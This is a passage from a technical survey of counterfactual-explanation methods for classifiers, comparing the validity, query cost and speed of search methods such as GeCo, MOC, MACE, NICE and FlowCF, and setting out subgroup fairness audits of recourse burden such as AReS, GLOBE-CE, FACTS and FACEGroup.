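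In the table of six candidates above, (35, 10) beats (33, 10) because its shortfall is 0.02 smaller. It also beats (38, 10) because both are valid and it is closer by 0.015. But under the tolerance, a candidate with a score of 0.495 counts as level with an approved one and can beat it by being clearly closer to the person.

### Doing more than the advice requires

Doyle-Finch and Freitas's second idea concerns people who overshoot the suggested change. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that a salary of £50,000 would be enough and find a job that pays £55,000. They would expect approval, but a complicated classifier may approve them at £50,000 and reject them at £55,000.

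The test takes each changed number and pushes it further in the same direction, in ten steps, to the highest or lowest value in the training data. If the advice is £50,000 and the highest salary is £100,000, each step is £5,000. If the classifier approves every salary up to £80,000 and rejects £85,000, six of the ten steps succeed and the resilience is 0.6. The counterfactual's resilience $\bar R$ is the average over its changed numbers, and it becomes part of the first aim:

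$$o_1=\begin{cases}-\bar R(c) & \text{if } c \text{ is valid}\\[2pt] \min_{y'\in Y'}|f(c)-y'| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The best possible value is now −1, for a counterfactual that stays valid at every step. The test assumes that more of a good change is always better. This is reasonable for salaries but not for glucose or body weight, where the lowest value in the data may be dangerous and a good classifier should stop approving before that value is reached. The test also changes only one feature at a time.

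### Why 94 per cent against 45 is not the whole comparison

Doyle-Finch and Freitas ran their algorithm and MOC on three types of model and five datasets, usually with about 50 rejected people for each of the 15 combinations.

| Share of returned candidates that were valid | MOC | Ranked aims |
|---|---|---|
| Without the resilience test | 45% | 89% |
| With the resilience test | 46% | 98% |
| Both together | 45% | 94% |

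The resilience test probably helps the ranked search by separating resilient candidates from near misses. Under the tolerance, a near miss with a shortfall of 0.005 ties with a valid candidate that scores 0, but not with a resilient one that scores −0.9.

MOC returns a whole front of candidates by design, and the user can delete the invalid ones with no further queries. In the paper, without the resilience test, MOC returned about 64 candidates per person, of which about 25 were valid, while the ranked search returned one. The percentages count candidates rather than people, so they do not show that MOC left more people without a usable answer. An audit of burden should drop the invalid candidates and take the nearest of the rest, because averaging the distances of everything MOC returns would include near misses and make approval look closer than it is.

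The same problem affects the comparison on distance. MOC's candidates were closer to the person on average, at 0.042 against about 0.06, but more than half of them had not reached approval. When Doyle-Finch and Freitas compared the candidates in pairs, neither dominated the other in about 90 per cent of cases, and MOC's candidate dominated in most of the rest. Their own algorithm won more than 80 per cent of the pairs by the ranked criterion. Each search did better by the standard it was built to meet, and the choice between them depends on whether the user needs one answer or several.

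*Multi-SpaCE* (2025), which searches for counterfactuals in time series, uses a Pareto front but gives priority to validity. It penalizes invalid candidates on every aim, so that any valid counterfactual dominates any invalid one. In the example above, this would push (33, 10) off the first front without prioritizing among the other aims. MOC's penalty, by contrast, changes a candidate's rank but not its scores on the aims.

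Other researchers have applied the approach to more than tables of personal data. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, combined a three-aim search with a network that generates realistic images. *EvoMorph* (2026) uses NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, to alter pulse waveforms recorded by a light sensor on the skin, and explains a model that predicts a number rather than a category.

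### One counterfactual for several models

Models trained on the same data can be equally accurate but give different results for the same person. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) gives the example of a bank applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another, so the change required depends on which model the bank happened to choose.

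Kinjo's search gives each model its own aim and turns distance into a limit:

$$\min_{c}\;\big(\text{loss}(y_t,f_1(c)),\ldots,\text{loss}(y_t,f_m(c))\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad d(x,c)\le C$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_m$ are the most accurate models, $y_t$ is the target, and $C$ is the largest change allowed. NSGA-II searches for the Pareto front.

To test whether such advice helps, Kinjo created two synthetic datasets in which the true outcome of any change was known. The models predicted a number, and the aim was to raise it as far as the limit allowed. All four models were about equally accurate on the first dataset, but linear regression was much worse than the others on the second. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that improved the true outcome.

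| Model or models searched | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LightGBM, a set of trees trained in sequence | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One model that blends all four | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Best two, separate aims | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Best three, separate aims | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| All four, separate aims | 1.00 | 0.79 |

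In the second set, the neural network alone did better than any combination. But a bank could not have known this in advance, and choosing the most accurate model would have led it to LightGBM, which scored 0.71. Using several models protected against that choice, as long as the poor fourth model was left out. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 20 starting cases, and in another of Kinjo's tests the same three-model setting scored 0.80 instead of 0.96.

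The experiment also varied the search method. Kinjo used the genetic algorithm only for the combinations and a gradient-based method for the single models and the blend. Gradients are of little use on tree-based models, and in the second set those searches proposed changes three to four times as large as the limit allowed. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the genetic algorithm rather than from using several models. Running the genetic algorithm on each model alone would separate the two effects.

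Kinjo argues that with separate aims, by definition, no model's result gets worse. This is true of a Pareto improvement, a step that helps on at least one aim and harms none, but not of every member of the Pareto front. If one model scores a candidate above all the others, that candidate stays on the front even if a second model scores it below the applicant's original record. A person who wants advice that holds whichever model the bank uses still has to check the candidates and keep only those that every model classifies as approved.

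## What the search costs for one person and for a whole audit, from 2021

A single rejected applicant needs one search, but an audit of burden needs one for every rejected person it covers. Most of the cost comes from queries, because every new candidate has to go through the classifier. The total number is

$$Q=N\times C\times R$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $C$ the number of candidates evaluated per person, and $R$ the number of runs per person. $R$ is 1 if the auditor runs each search once. It goes up if the auditor repeats the searches to see how much the random choices of a genetic algorithm affect the result, or runs them once with race frozen and once with race free.

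### Queries for 10,000 people

For the Adult data, Sharma and colleagues kept 1,000 candidates for 500 generations, which implies up to 500,000 queries per person. The number may be lower, because a candidate that mutation and crossover leave unchanged doesn't need a second query. If mutation (probability 0.2) and crossover (probability 0.5) apply to each candidate independently, about 60 per cent of candidates change in each generation, and a program that stores earlier answers needs about 300,000 queries. Filling the random starting population can add many more queries if the classifier approves few random records.

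GeCo needs far fewer candidates because it starts from the rejected person and stops once its best answers no longer change. On the same data, Schleich and Zhang counted an average of 15,300 candidates over fewer than five generations. The number was 18,100 for the Taiwanese credit-card customers and 62,800 for a set of insurance records with 29 features.

Based on the Adult figures, one run for each of 10,000 rejected people would take 5 billion queries with CERTIFAI and 153 million with GeCo. If the queries ran in sequence at 10 milliseconds each, and at a hypothetical price of $0.001 each, GeCo would take about 18 days and cost $153,000, while CERTIFAI would take 19 months and cost $5 million. Five runs per person would multiply all of these figures by five. Sending 100 queries at a time would cut GeCo's 18 days to a little over four hours, but the price would stay the same.

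### Which classifiers are that slow or expensive

Most classifiers for tables of personal data are much faster than this when they run on the auditor's own computer. On a single decision tree, GeCo's entire search took less than 300 milliseconds per person. At that speed, searching for 10,000 people would take less than 50 minutes.

The search takes longer with larger models. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) timed a simple look-up of the nearest suitable record. It took 3.7 milliseconds with a neural network and 61.8 with a random forest, a difference they attributed to the forest's slower predictions.

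Ten milliseconds is realistic for a classifier that the auditor queries over the internet, where the network round trip can easily take longer than the prediction. A large language model that reads each application is slower, often taking a second or more, and providers usually charge by the amount of text. The 18 days and the $153,000 are therefore mainly a problem for outside auditors, who are also the most likely to have only black-box access.

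Language models can also make the search itself resource-intensive. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026), a language model proposes candidates and an ordinary classifier checks them. The budget limits calls to the language model because generating candidates typically uses more resources than any other part of the search. The paper reports classifier queries separately.

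### How GeCo saves time

In Schleich and Zhang's tests with a decision tree, GeCo was about 20 times faster than MACE, the method that uses a logic solver, and 5.6 times faster than their own version of CERTIFAI. The comparison with CERTIFAI is cleaner because they wrote both genetic algorithms in Julia. MACE's published code is in Python, so part of the gap between GeCo and MACE may come from the language.

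Selection and mutation took up over 95 per cent of GeCo's running time, and Schleich and Zhang found a way to speed up each.

For mutation, GeCo stores only the features that differ from the person's record. In one example, the person is 22, has a high-school education, works in the service sector and earns 10,000. Storing all four features for nine candidates would take 36 values. GeCo instead groups the candidates by which features they change, so the three that change only age go into a table with a single column. This reduces the total to 11 values. On Yelp restaurant reviews, with 34 features, this method made the stored population 60 times smaller and mutation 4.7 times faster.

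For selection, GeCo calculates the fixed part of the model in advance. If a group of candidates differs from the person only in age, every test in a decision tree that concerns another feature has a known result. The whole tree may shrink to a single question, such as whether age is above 30. In a neural network, each unit in the first layer multiplies the features by weights and adds up the results:

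$$y=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{b+\sum_{j\notin\Delta}w_jx_j}_{\text{computed once}}+\sum_{j\in\Delta}w_jx'_j\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changed features, $x_j$ the person's original value, $x'_j$ the candidate's value, $w_j$ the weight, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a fixed function. If only one of 14 features changes, the other 13 multiplications need to be done only once. The saving usually ends at the first layer, because every unit in the next layer depends on all the units before it. The extra preparation made GeCo slower on the larger of the two networks that Schleich and Zhang tried.

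The two methods work best together, and combining them made GeCo up to five times faster. A classifier normally needs a complete record, so storing only the changes means rebuilding each record before every query, which made selection up to 1.6 times slower in one test. A model with the fixed part already filled in can take the short records directly.

GeCo needs the model's thresholds or weights to calculate part of it in advance, so doing this gives up black-box access, as Schleich and Zhang point out. An outside auditor can still use the other method, storing only the changes. Neither method reduces the number of candidates, so an auditor who pays per query saves no money.

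Rules about which changes are allowed can also save time, because they leave fewer values to try. The full set of rules made GeCo 19 per cent faster on the Adult data and 10 per cent faster on the credit-card data. Searches take longer for people who are far from approval. In tests with artificial classifiers, the running time rose in proportion to the number of features that had to change, so an audit spends most of its time on the people with the highest burden.

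### Logic solvers and exact maps

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduces MACE, which translates the classifier, the distance and any rules about allowed changes into logical formulas instead of submitting candidates to the classifier. A solver then determines whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. If one does, MACE halves the distance and tries again. If none does, the solver has proved that the nearest counterfactual is further away, and MACE tries a distance halfway between the largest that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

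For the applicant who earns 30 and owes 10, the smallest possible distance was 0.05. Starting from a range of 0 to 1, the solver would find a counterfactual within 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, but none within 0.031 or 0.047. The seventh attempt, at 0.055, would succeed, so the distance to the nearest counterfactual must be between 0.047 and 0.055. Ten attempts would narrow the range to a width of 0.001.

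This gives an auditor a proven lower limit on each person's distance, which a genetic algorithm cannot provide. In Karimi and colleagues' tests, MACE also found a counterfactual for everyone, and on the Adult data its counterfactuals were on average 70 per cent closer than those of other methods. But it needs the model's code. The paper's title calls MACE "model-agnostic", meaning that it can handle many types of model, provided somebody can translate them. It can also be extremely slow. Schleich and Zhang gave up on testing it with random forests because each explanation took about 30 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 people would take about 208 days.

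MACE's tolerance can also make a large difference to its results. When Schleich and Zhang ran it with a tolerance of 0.001, GeCo's answers were closer on average despite MACE's guarantee, probably because many of the smallest changes are so tiny that 0.001 is large by comparison. When Karimi and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00001 for a decision tree on the credit-card data, MACE's advantage over a look-up of existing records rose from 66 to 96 per cent. The tighter setting needs 17 attempts instead of ten.

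*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) presents a faster exact method for tree-based models. A random forest divides all possible records into boxes and gives every record in a box the same decision, so the nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the closest approved box. The method lists the boxes once and sorts them into a tree of larger boxes that contain smaller ones. For each person, it searches the tree and skips any large box whose nearest edge is further away than the best answer so far. It can skip thousands of small boxes this way without missing the closest one.

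With forests of 100 trees, this took between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds per person. At 50 milliseconds each, 10,000 people would take about eight minutes once the boxes are built. The method needs the full structure of the forest, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the trees. Khouna and colleagues tested trees at most seven levels deep, whereas some forests in GeCo's tests had trees up to ten levels deep. An auditor with full access to a forest of moderate depth has little reason to use a genetic algorithm when only the distance matters.

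### Copying from the nearest case

NICE, which copies values one at a time from the nearest real person with the desired outcome, needs only black-box access and gets by with very few queries. In each round, it tries every value it has not yet copied and keeps the best. With $m$ features, the number of queries is at most

$$m+(m-1)+\dots+1=\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

or 105 for the 14 features of the Adult data, against GeCo's 15,300 candidates. The auditor must also query the classifier once for each record in the data to find out who has the desired outcome. NICE considers only people whom the classifier got right, so it needs true outcomes too, but a lender has these for the people it approved.

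The tradeoff is a longer distance from the applicant's record. Suppose the nearest approved person earns 40 and owes 8. NICE tries the applicant's record with an income of 40 and then with a debt of 8. The lender approves the first and rejects the second, so NICE recommends an income of 40. An income of 35 would have been enough, but NICE cannot try it because neither person has that income. The search took only two queries, but the distance is twice the minimum.

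Brughmans and colleagues compared NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets, explaining 200 predictions for each dataset and type of model. None of the methods could use the model's internals.

| Method | Average time, neural network | Average time, random forest | Share explained, network / forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If look-up | 0.006 s | 0.1 s | 100% / 100% |
| NICE, fewest changes | 0.015 s | 0.6 s | 100% / 100% |
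| GeCo | 1.6 s | 6.5 s | 49% / 39% |
| DiCE, without gradients | 131 s | 2,017 s | 70% / 63% |

GeCo's failures are surprising, since it had found an answer for all 5,000 people in its own developers' main test. The text of the NICE paper gives shares of 32 and 36 per cent, even lower than those in its tables. Either way, an auditor cannot count on GeCo to find an answer for everyone in new data, and a group's average distance means little if half of its members have no answer.

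NICE slows down when there are many features, because the number of queries grows with the square of the number of features. In the benchmark for the R package, Dandl and colleagues found that NICE took 17 times as long as their genetic algorithm, MOC, on data with 100 features, where one search can need 5,050 queries. They also ran NICE once for each of three aims and did not let it stop at the first success, which added to its work. With few features, NICE was faster than MOC. Generating the counterfactuals for even this small benchmark, which covered ten people for each of 30 combinations of model and dataset, took 37 hours spread over 14 processors.

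### Different methods called DiCE

Two papers report very different speeds for DiCE because they tested different methods under that name. The original DiCE, by Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, follows the model's gradient to find several different counterfactuals at once. Brughmans and colleagues used a much slower version that works without the gradient, and it took over half an hour per person on random forests. Schleich and Zhang tested a network that Divyat Mahajan and colleagues had trained to produce counterfactuals directly, and found it 15.5 times faster than GeCo on a neural network.

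*CounterFlowNet* (2026) used two more versions of DiCE as baselines, one based on random search and one on a genetic algorithm. A running time for "DiCE" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used and what access that version had. In Schleich and Zhang's test, the fast version changed an average of 5.3 features.

### Generators that answer in one pass

Mahajan's network belongs to a family of models that are trained once to turn rejected records into approved ones, and then produce each person's explanation with a single calculation. In *DiCoFlex* (2025), such a model was orders of magnitude faster than methods that run a new search for each person, including the original DiCE and the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues.

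*FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) needs no queries to the classifier when it explains a decision. It first trains a stand-in that imitates the classifier's decisions. It then pairs each rejected record with the ten nearest approved ones, and a network learns the typical change from rejected to approved. A second network learns which of these changes to cancel, leaving those features at exactly their old values. Finally, the first network learns to make the remaining changes smaller. Training plus explanations for 1,000 people took less than 35 seconds per dataset on one graphics card.

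The stand-in needs the classifier's decision on each training record, or 32,561 queries for the Adult data. An auditor should add one query per person to check the result. The table compares the time and cost of auditing 10,000 people on these data, again assuming 10 milliseconds and $0.001 per query. It leaves out the methods' own computing time.

| Method | Queries per person | Queries made once | Total | Time in sequence | Price |
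|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFAI | up to 500,000 | – | 5 billion | 19 months | $5 million |
| GeCo | 15,300 | – | 153 million | 18 days | $153,000 |
| NICE | up to 105 | 32,561 | 1.1 million | 3 hours | $1,100 |
| FlowCF, with a check | 1 | 32,561 | 43,000 | 7 minutes | $43 |

The check is necessary because the generator is sometimes wrong. On average, about 94 per cent of FlowCF's answers were valid, but the rate was only 84 per cent on the credit-card data and 89 per cent on a set of bank marketing records. At 84 per cent, an audit of 10,000 people would have no distance for 1,600 of them. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi calculated distances only for the valid answers. If the generator fails most often for people who are far from approval, an audit that leaves out the invalid answers will understate the burden, especially for the group with more such people.

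FlowCF's small distances also apply only to numerical features, so it may measure burden poorly even if it is excellent for giving quick advice. It changed 29 per cent of numerical features on average, while its best competitor changed 89 per cent. But on the Adult data it changed almost half of the eight categorical features, such as occupation, while the original DiCE changed about 1 per cent. Gower distance counts each switched category as a full-range change, so FlowCF's counterfactuals would be far from the original cases by that measure.

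### Methods that economise on queries

Some searches fall between the generators and the genetic algorithms and are designed for use when queries to the classifier must be limited. *ACE* (2025) uses Bayesian estimation to choose each query based on the results of earlier ones, and it worked on data with 21 to 784 features. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes a method that uses its queries to train a stand-in for the classifier in the region around the person, then searches the stand-in without further queries. It needed fewer queries than two other black-box methods, and the share of valid answers soon stopped improving as the number of queries grew. As with LORE, a change can work on the stand-in but fail on the classifier. One final query per person will detect such failures but won't fix them.

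Recent benchmarks don't show how genetic algorithms compare with these newer methods. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, tested 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. Computing times ranged from under one second to over 470 seconds, but the paper doesn't specify whether they are for one person or a whole batch. Neither these 14 methods nor the six that Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared with FlowCF include a genetic algorithm or NICE. The direct speed comparisons in the NICE paper and the R package's benchmark, from 2022 and 2023, are therefore still the most useful for choosing between them.

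### Auditing a sample

The usual way to save money is to run the search for fewer people. In their robustness test of image classifiers, Sharma and colleagues used only 5,000 pictures, 50 drawn at random from each category, because the training data contained millions and a full run was not feasible. Their earlier test on handwritten digits had used 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations, which implies up to 30 million queries for a single picture.

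A sample introduces sampling error, because a different random draw would have given different averages. For the gap in burden between groups $A$ and $B$, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people sampled from a group and $s$ the standard deviation of their distances. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both,

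$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.0025}{50}+\frac{0.0025}{50}}=0.01$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. If the measured gap is 0.03, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the gap is 0.01, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, and the audit cannot tell which group is worse off. Halving the error takes four times as many people. With GeCo's number of candidates and the same assumptions as before, the costs are:

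| People per group | Standard error | Queries | Time in sequence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.5 million | 4 hours | $1,530 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 6.1 million | 17 hours | $6,120 |
| 800 | 0.0025 | 24.5 million | 3 days | $24,480 |

For most purposes, a few hundred people per group are enough, and auditing all 10,000 would be a waste of money.

The standard error also depends on how the auditor draws the sample. If a minority makes up a tenth of the rejected applicants, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten of its members, and the standard error will be 0.017. Drawing 50 from each group lowers it to 0.01 with the same sample size. The auditor should also sample from rejected people rather than from all applicants. Van Rosmalen and colleagues sampled from all credit-card customers and so had very few rejections to average. Finding out who has been rejected takes only one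 query per applicant.

An auditor with a fixed number of runs also has to choose between including more people and running more searches for each person. Suppose distances have a standard deviation of 0.05 between people and 0.02 between runs for the same person. With 100 runs per group, searching once for each of 100 people gives the group's average distance a standard error of 0.005. Searching five times for each of 20 people and averaging the results gives 0.011. Including more people is therefore better for estimating an average. Repeated runs are useful when the auditor keeps the closest counterfactual from each person's runs, since this makes the distances more accurate.

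The formula for the standard error works poorly in small samples when a few people are extremely far from approval. Sharma and colleagues assumed that their distances followed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, but their results don't fit it. For the network Inception-v3, the average distance was 1.17 and the interval ran from 1.09 to 1.25. With 5,000 independent pictures, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.9. Since no distance can be below 1, a few pictures must have had very large distances, unless Sharma and colleagues calculated the interval in some other way. An auditor who sees this pattern should report the median as well as the average, and can estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the measured distances. A larger sample makes both the median and the average more precise, but it doesn't correct for searches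 that stop too far from the person.

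## Measuring and equalising burden across groups and subgroups, from 2019

To calculate burden, an auditor finds a separate counterfactual for each rejected person and averages the distances. An employer or government that wants to narrow a gap may instead need to know whether a single intervention, such as a training course, would get many people approved at once, and in which groups. From 2020, several research teams built audits to answer this question. Others, starting in 2019, tried to remove the gaps by retraining the classifier or changing the explanations.

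### Coverage and cost

Coverage is the share of a group's rejected members whom a change, or at least one change from a short list, would get approved. For a list $S$ and a group $G$,

$$\text{coverage}(S,G)=\frac{\big|\{x\in G:\; f(a(x))=1 \text{ for some } a\in S\}\big|}{|G|}$$

where $a(x)$ is the person's record after the change $a$, and $f$ equals 1 for approval. An auditor can also set a budget and count only the changes that cost no more than that.

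*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* shows why the budget matters with an example of ten employees, five from each of two racial groups, whom a classifier has passed over for promotion. The burden, or average cost, is higher for group B (2.2) than for group A (2) only because one member of B faces a cost of 6. Four of the five employees in group B could be promoted at a cost of 2 or less, compared with three of the five in group A. Costs of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for group A and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 for group B would fit these figures, and they give the following coverage.

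| Budget | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

If an employee can manage a change of at most 2 in a year, group A is worse off despite its lower burden. If the limit is 3, group B is worse off.

In this table, each employee makes the change with the lowest cost for them. The comparison can give a different result if everyone gets the same change. In another part of the example, the two groups have identical costs, but members of the first need to win more valuable projects and members of the second need to finish projects faster. A course in working faster would get two-thirds of the second group promoted and nobody in the first, a difference that burden does not measure.

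### AReS: a few rules for each subgroup

In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) wanted decision-makers to be able to check a model's recourse before using the model. Their method, AReS, summarises the recourse for a whole population in a few two-level rules. The outer level names a subgroup, such as women under 30. The inner level gives a starting point and a change, such as "if the job is clerical and the working week is under 40 hours, keep the job and work 40 hours or more".

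AReS first lists the combinations of feature values that occur in at least 1 per cent of the data. From these it builds candidate rules, and then it looks for the set of rules $R$ that maximises

$$\lambda_1\big(U_1-\text{wrong}(R)\big)+\lambda_2\,\text{cover}(R)+\lambda_3\big(U_3-\text{cost}(R)\big)+\lambda_4\big(U_4-\text{change}(R)\big)$$

Here *wrong* is the number of people for whom the recommended change fails, *cover* the number whose data match a rule, *cost* the difficulty of the features that change, and *change* the size of the changes. The constants $U$ keep the terms from going negative, and the weights $\lambda$ set their relative importance. In the experiments, a set could have at most 20 rules and ten subgroups, so that people could read it. (*Cover* includes people for whom the change fails, so it is a looser measure than coverage as defined above.)

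AReS can use experts' answers to questions such as "Is it harder to raise your income or to open a bank account?" to estimate how difficult each feature is to change. If three-quarters of the experts choose income, a standard statistical model sets income's difficulty score 1.1 units above the account's, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3, the ratio of the votes. However, Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the experts with random numbers, so the scores they report don't describe real difficulty.

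On bail records, with a random forest as the classifier, the changes recommended by the rules succeeded for 97 per cent of rejected people. On German credit records they succeeded for only 40 per cent, though the three rival methods did worse, at 16 to 31 per cent. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) later described a more efficient way to generate good candidate rules.

Rawal and Lakkaraju also tested whether people could spot discrimination from the rules. They built a model that required members of one race to change twice as many features, and showed 21 participants either AReS's rules or averages of individual explanations. Of those who saw the rules, 90 per cent detected the bias, compared with two of the ten who saw averages. This test favoured AReS because the biased model was itself a set of two-level rules. In a later test with a logistic regression, 89 per cent of participants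 detected the bias with each kind of explanation. All of these models were biased, so the study does not show how often people given the rules would see bias in a fair model. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can report biases that don't exist and hide real ones, especially in small subgroups, and they recommend running it several times with different settings.

### GLOBE-CE: one direction, scaled for each person

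A rule that tells everyone in a subgroup to earn £10,000 more asks too much of someone who is £1,000 short. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) keeps the direction of the change the same for the whole group but lets its size vary:

$$x'=x+k(x)\,\delta$$

The vector $\delta$ is the shared direction, and $k(x)$ is how far each person must move along it. The lender from the earlier examples approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 25. If $\delta$ is "earn 3 more and owe 2 less", an applicant earning 30 and owing 10 needs $k=1$, which takes them to 33 and 8, while one earning 28 and owing 18 needs $k=3$, which takes them to 37 and 12. An auditor can then compare groups by the values of $k$ their members need, or by the share of each group that reaches approval below a chosen $k$.

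The shared direction is easy to understand, but it may lead to impossible records. *FACEGroup* reports a test on the Adult data in which GLOBE-CE produced 421 counterfactuals, counting each scale separately. About 85 per cent were a small step away from a real record. When the test also enforced rules such as never lowering a person's age, only one of the 421 (0.24 per cent) passed. GLOBE-CE had not been given these rules, so the test shows that it needs them but not whether it could follow them.

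### FACTS: several definitions of fairness for a subgroup

FACTS, the method in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, lists possible changes and counts how many people each one would get approved, whereas the usual search looks for the best change for each person. It compares women and men as follows.

1. Find the combinations of feature values that describe at least 1 per cent of the rejected women and at least 1 per cent of the rejected men. Each combination defines a subgroup, such as married clerks who work full-time.
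2. Find common combinations among approved people, and use them as possible changes.
3. Apply each suitable change to everyone in the subgroup and record the share of women and of men who would get approved.
4. Score the difference between women and men, and rank the subgroups by it.

Everyone in a subgroup starts from the same values of the features that change, so a given change is scored as equally difficult for all of them. A badly chosen measure of difficulty therefore affects women and men in the subgroup equally, which isn't true when an auditor averages individual distances.

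The score depends on the definition of fairness. Several of the paper's definitions give different answers for the ten employees above:

| What the auditor compares | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who can be promoted at any cost | 100% | 100% | neither |
| Share who can be promoted for a cost of 2 | 60% | 80% | A |
| Cost at which at least 70% can be promoted | 3 | 2 | A |
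| Average cost | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |

Another definition uses the largest gap in coverage at any budget, which is 20 percentage points here. Yet another counts how many different changes would each work for, say, 70 per cent of the group. It ignores cost, which is useful when nobody can sensibly compare the effort of changing jobs with that of studying for longer.

In the Adult data, one of the widest gaps between men and women was among married, full-time clerical workers. Working overtime and moving to a managerial job would have got 72 per cent of the rejected men approved. No change on the list would have got as many as 70 per cent of the rejected women approved.

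### FACEGroup: counterfactuals reached in small steps

FACEGroup uses only real records as counterfactuals and requires a believable route to each of them. It draws a graph in which every record is a point, and connects one record to another if the step between them is short and makes only allowed changes. On the Adult data, the longest permitted step was 0.4. An approved record can be a rejected person's counterfactual only if a chain of these steps leads to it. Since no step may change a person's race, the graph splits into separate pieces, which FACEGroup treats as subgroups.

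The method then chooses a limited number of approved records to serve as shared counterfactuals. It can either cover as many people as possible within a given distance, or minimise the furthest distance anyone has to go for a given coverage. An exact solution is slow on large graphs, so there is also a greedy version. For a fixed distance, this first picks the record that covers the most people, then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new people. Suppose record P is within reach of applicants 1 to 4, Q of 3 to 5, and R of 5 and 6. The greedy method picks P and then R, which covers all six. In general, it reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

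On the Adult data, full coverage took nine counterfactuals for women and 12 for men, with largest distances of 0.93 and 1.04. The paper interprets this as a sign that men's routes to approval are more varied. But the published percentages fit groups of 65 women and 438 men (63.08 per cent, for example, is 41 out of 65). A group nearly seven times as large will tend to need more counterfactuals, and to include someone who is further away, even if the classifier treats both groups alike. Group size may also explain why the largest subgroups, which the paper describes as Black women and Black men, had the largest distances. These labels are puzzling, because the paper names all three of the women's subgroups and none is white, although most people in the Adult data are.

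Comparing the groups' coverage for the same number of counterfactuals is fairer. With one counterfactual, coverage was at most 66 per cent for men and 63 per cent for women. With nine, it was 99 per cent for men and 100 per cent for women. The differences are small, and which group has higher coverage depends on how many counterfactuals the auditor allows.

To avoid relying on a single budget, *FACEGroup* also measures the area under the curve of coverage against cost. For the ten employees, the area between budgets of 0 and 6 is 4.0 for group A and 3.8 for group B. When each person can take their own lowest-cost change and the range of budgets is wide enough for everyone, this area equals the largest budget minus the average cost, here 6 − 2 and 6 − 2.2. It therefore ranks the groups as burden does and is equally sensitive to the one employee whose cost is 6. If the range stops at 3, the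 areas are 1.0 and 1.4, which reverses the ranking. The area is more informative when the number of counterfactuals is limited, because it then also reflects how well a few shared changes serve the group.

### Hidden gaps and chance findings

Comparing all women with all men can miss gaps that run in opposite directions in different subgroups. Suppose a change would get 30 per cent of female clerks and 70 per cent of male clerks approved, while among sales staff it would get 70 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men approved. If both jobs are equally common among women and men, coverage is 50 per cent for each sex, and the overall comparison shows no gap. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in their work on classifiers' decisions, and the subgroup audits extend the idea to recourse.

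Earlier audits of the Adult data had reported only subgroups with bias against women, but FACTS found subgroups in which men were worse off. One consisted of white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and did not live with family. Getting married would have got 70 per cent of the women approved, but no change reached 70 per cent for the men, so the unfairness score under this definition was infinite and the subgroup ranked first. It is debatable whether an auditor should count marriage as recourse.

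That finding is much weaker than its infinite score suggests. The score was infinite because the two shares fell on either side of the 70 per cent threshold. Under the definition that compares the overall shares, the gap was only 11 percentage points and the subgroup ranked 2,950th. The subgroup also contained only about 140 people. With 70 of each sex, the margin of error on such a gap is about 16 points either way, so chance alone could have produced the gap.

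Searching many subgroups makes such results very likely. The audit divided 10,205 rejected people into 12,880 overlapping subgroups. If the classifier treated women and men alike in every one of them, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would still flag up to 644 on average. For its definition based on the largest gap in coverage, *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* gives a threshold that allows for the size of the subgroup:

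$$\sqrt{-\ln\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\,\frac{n_0+n_1}{2\,n_0\,n_1}}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of women and men, and $\alpha$ is the error rate. With 50 of each and an error rate of 5 per cent, a gap has to exceed 27 points in a single test. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 12,880 tests below 5 per cent, an auditor could divide $\alpha$ by 12,880, which raises the threshold to 51 points. Few real gaps are that large. A more practical approach is to search for subgroups in one half of the data and test only the most striking ones on the other half. The paper's rankings use neither correction, and they list a subgroup as fair only if its score is exactly zero, so they are best treated as a list of subgroups to investigate.

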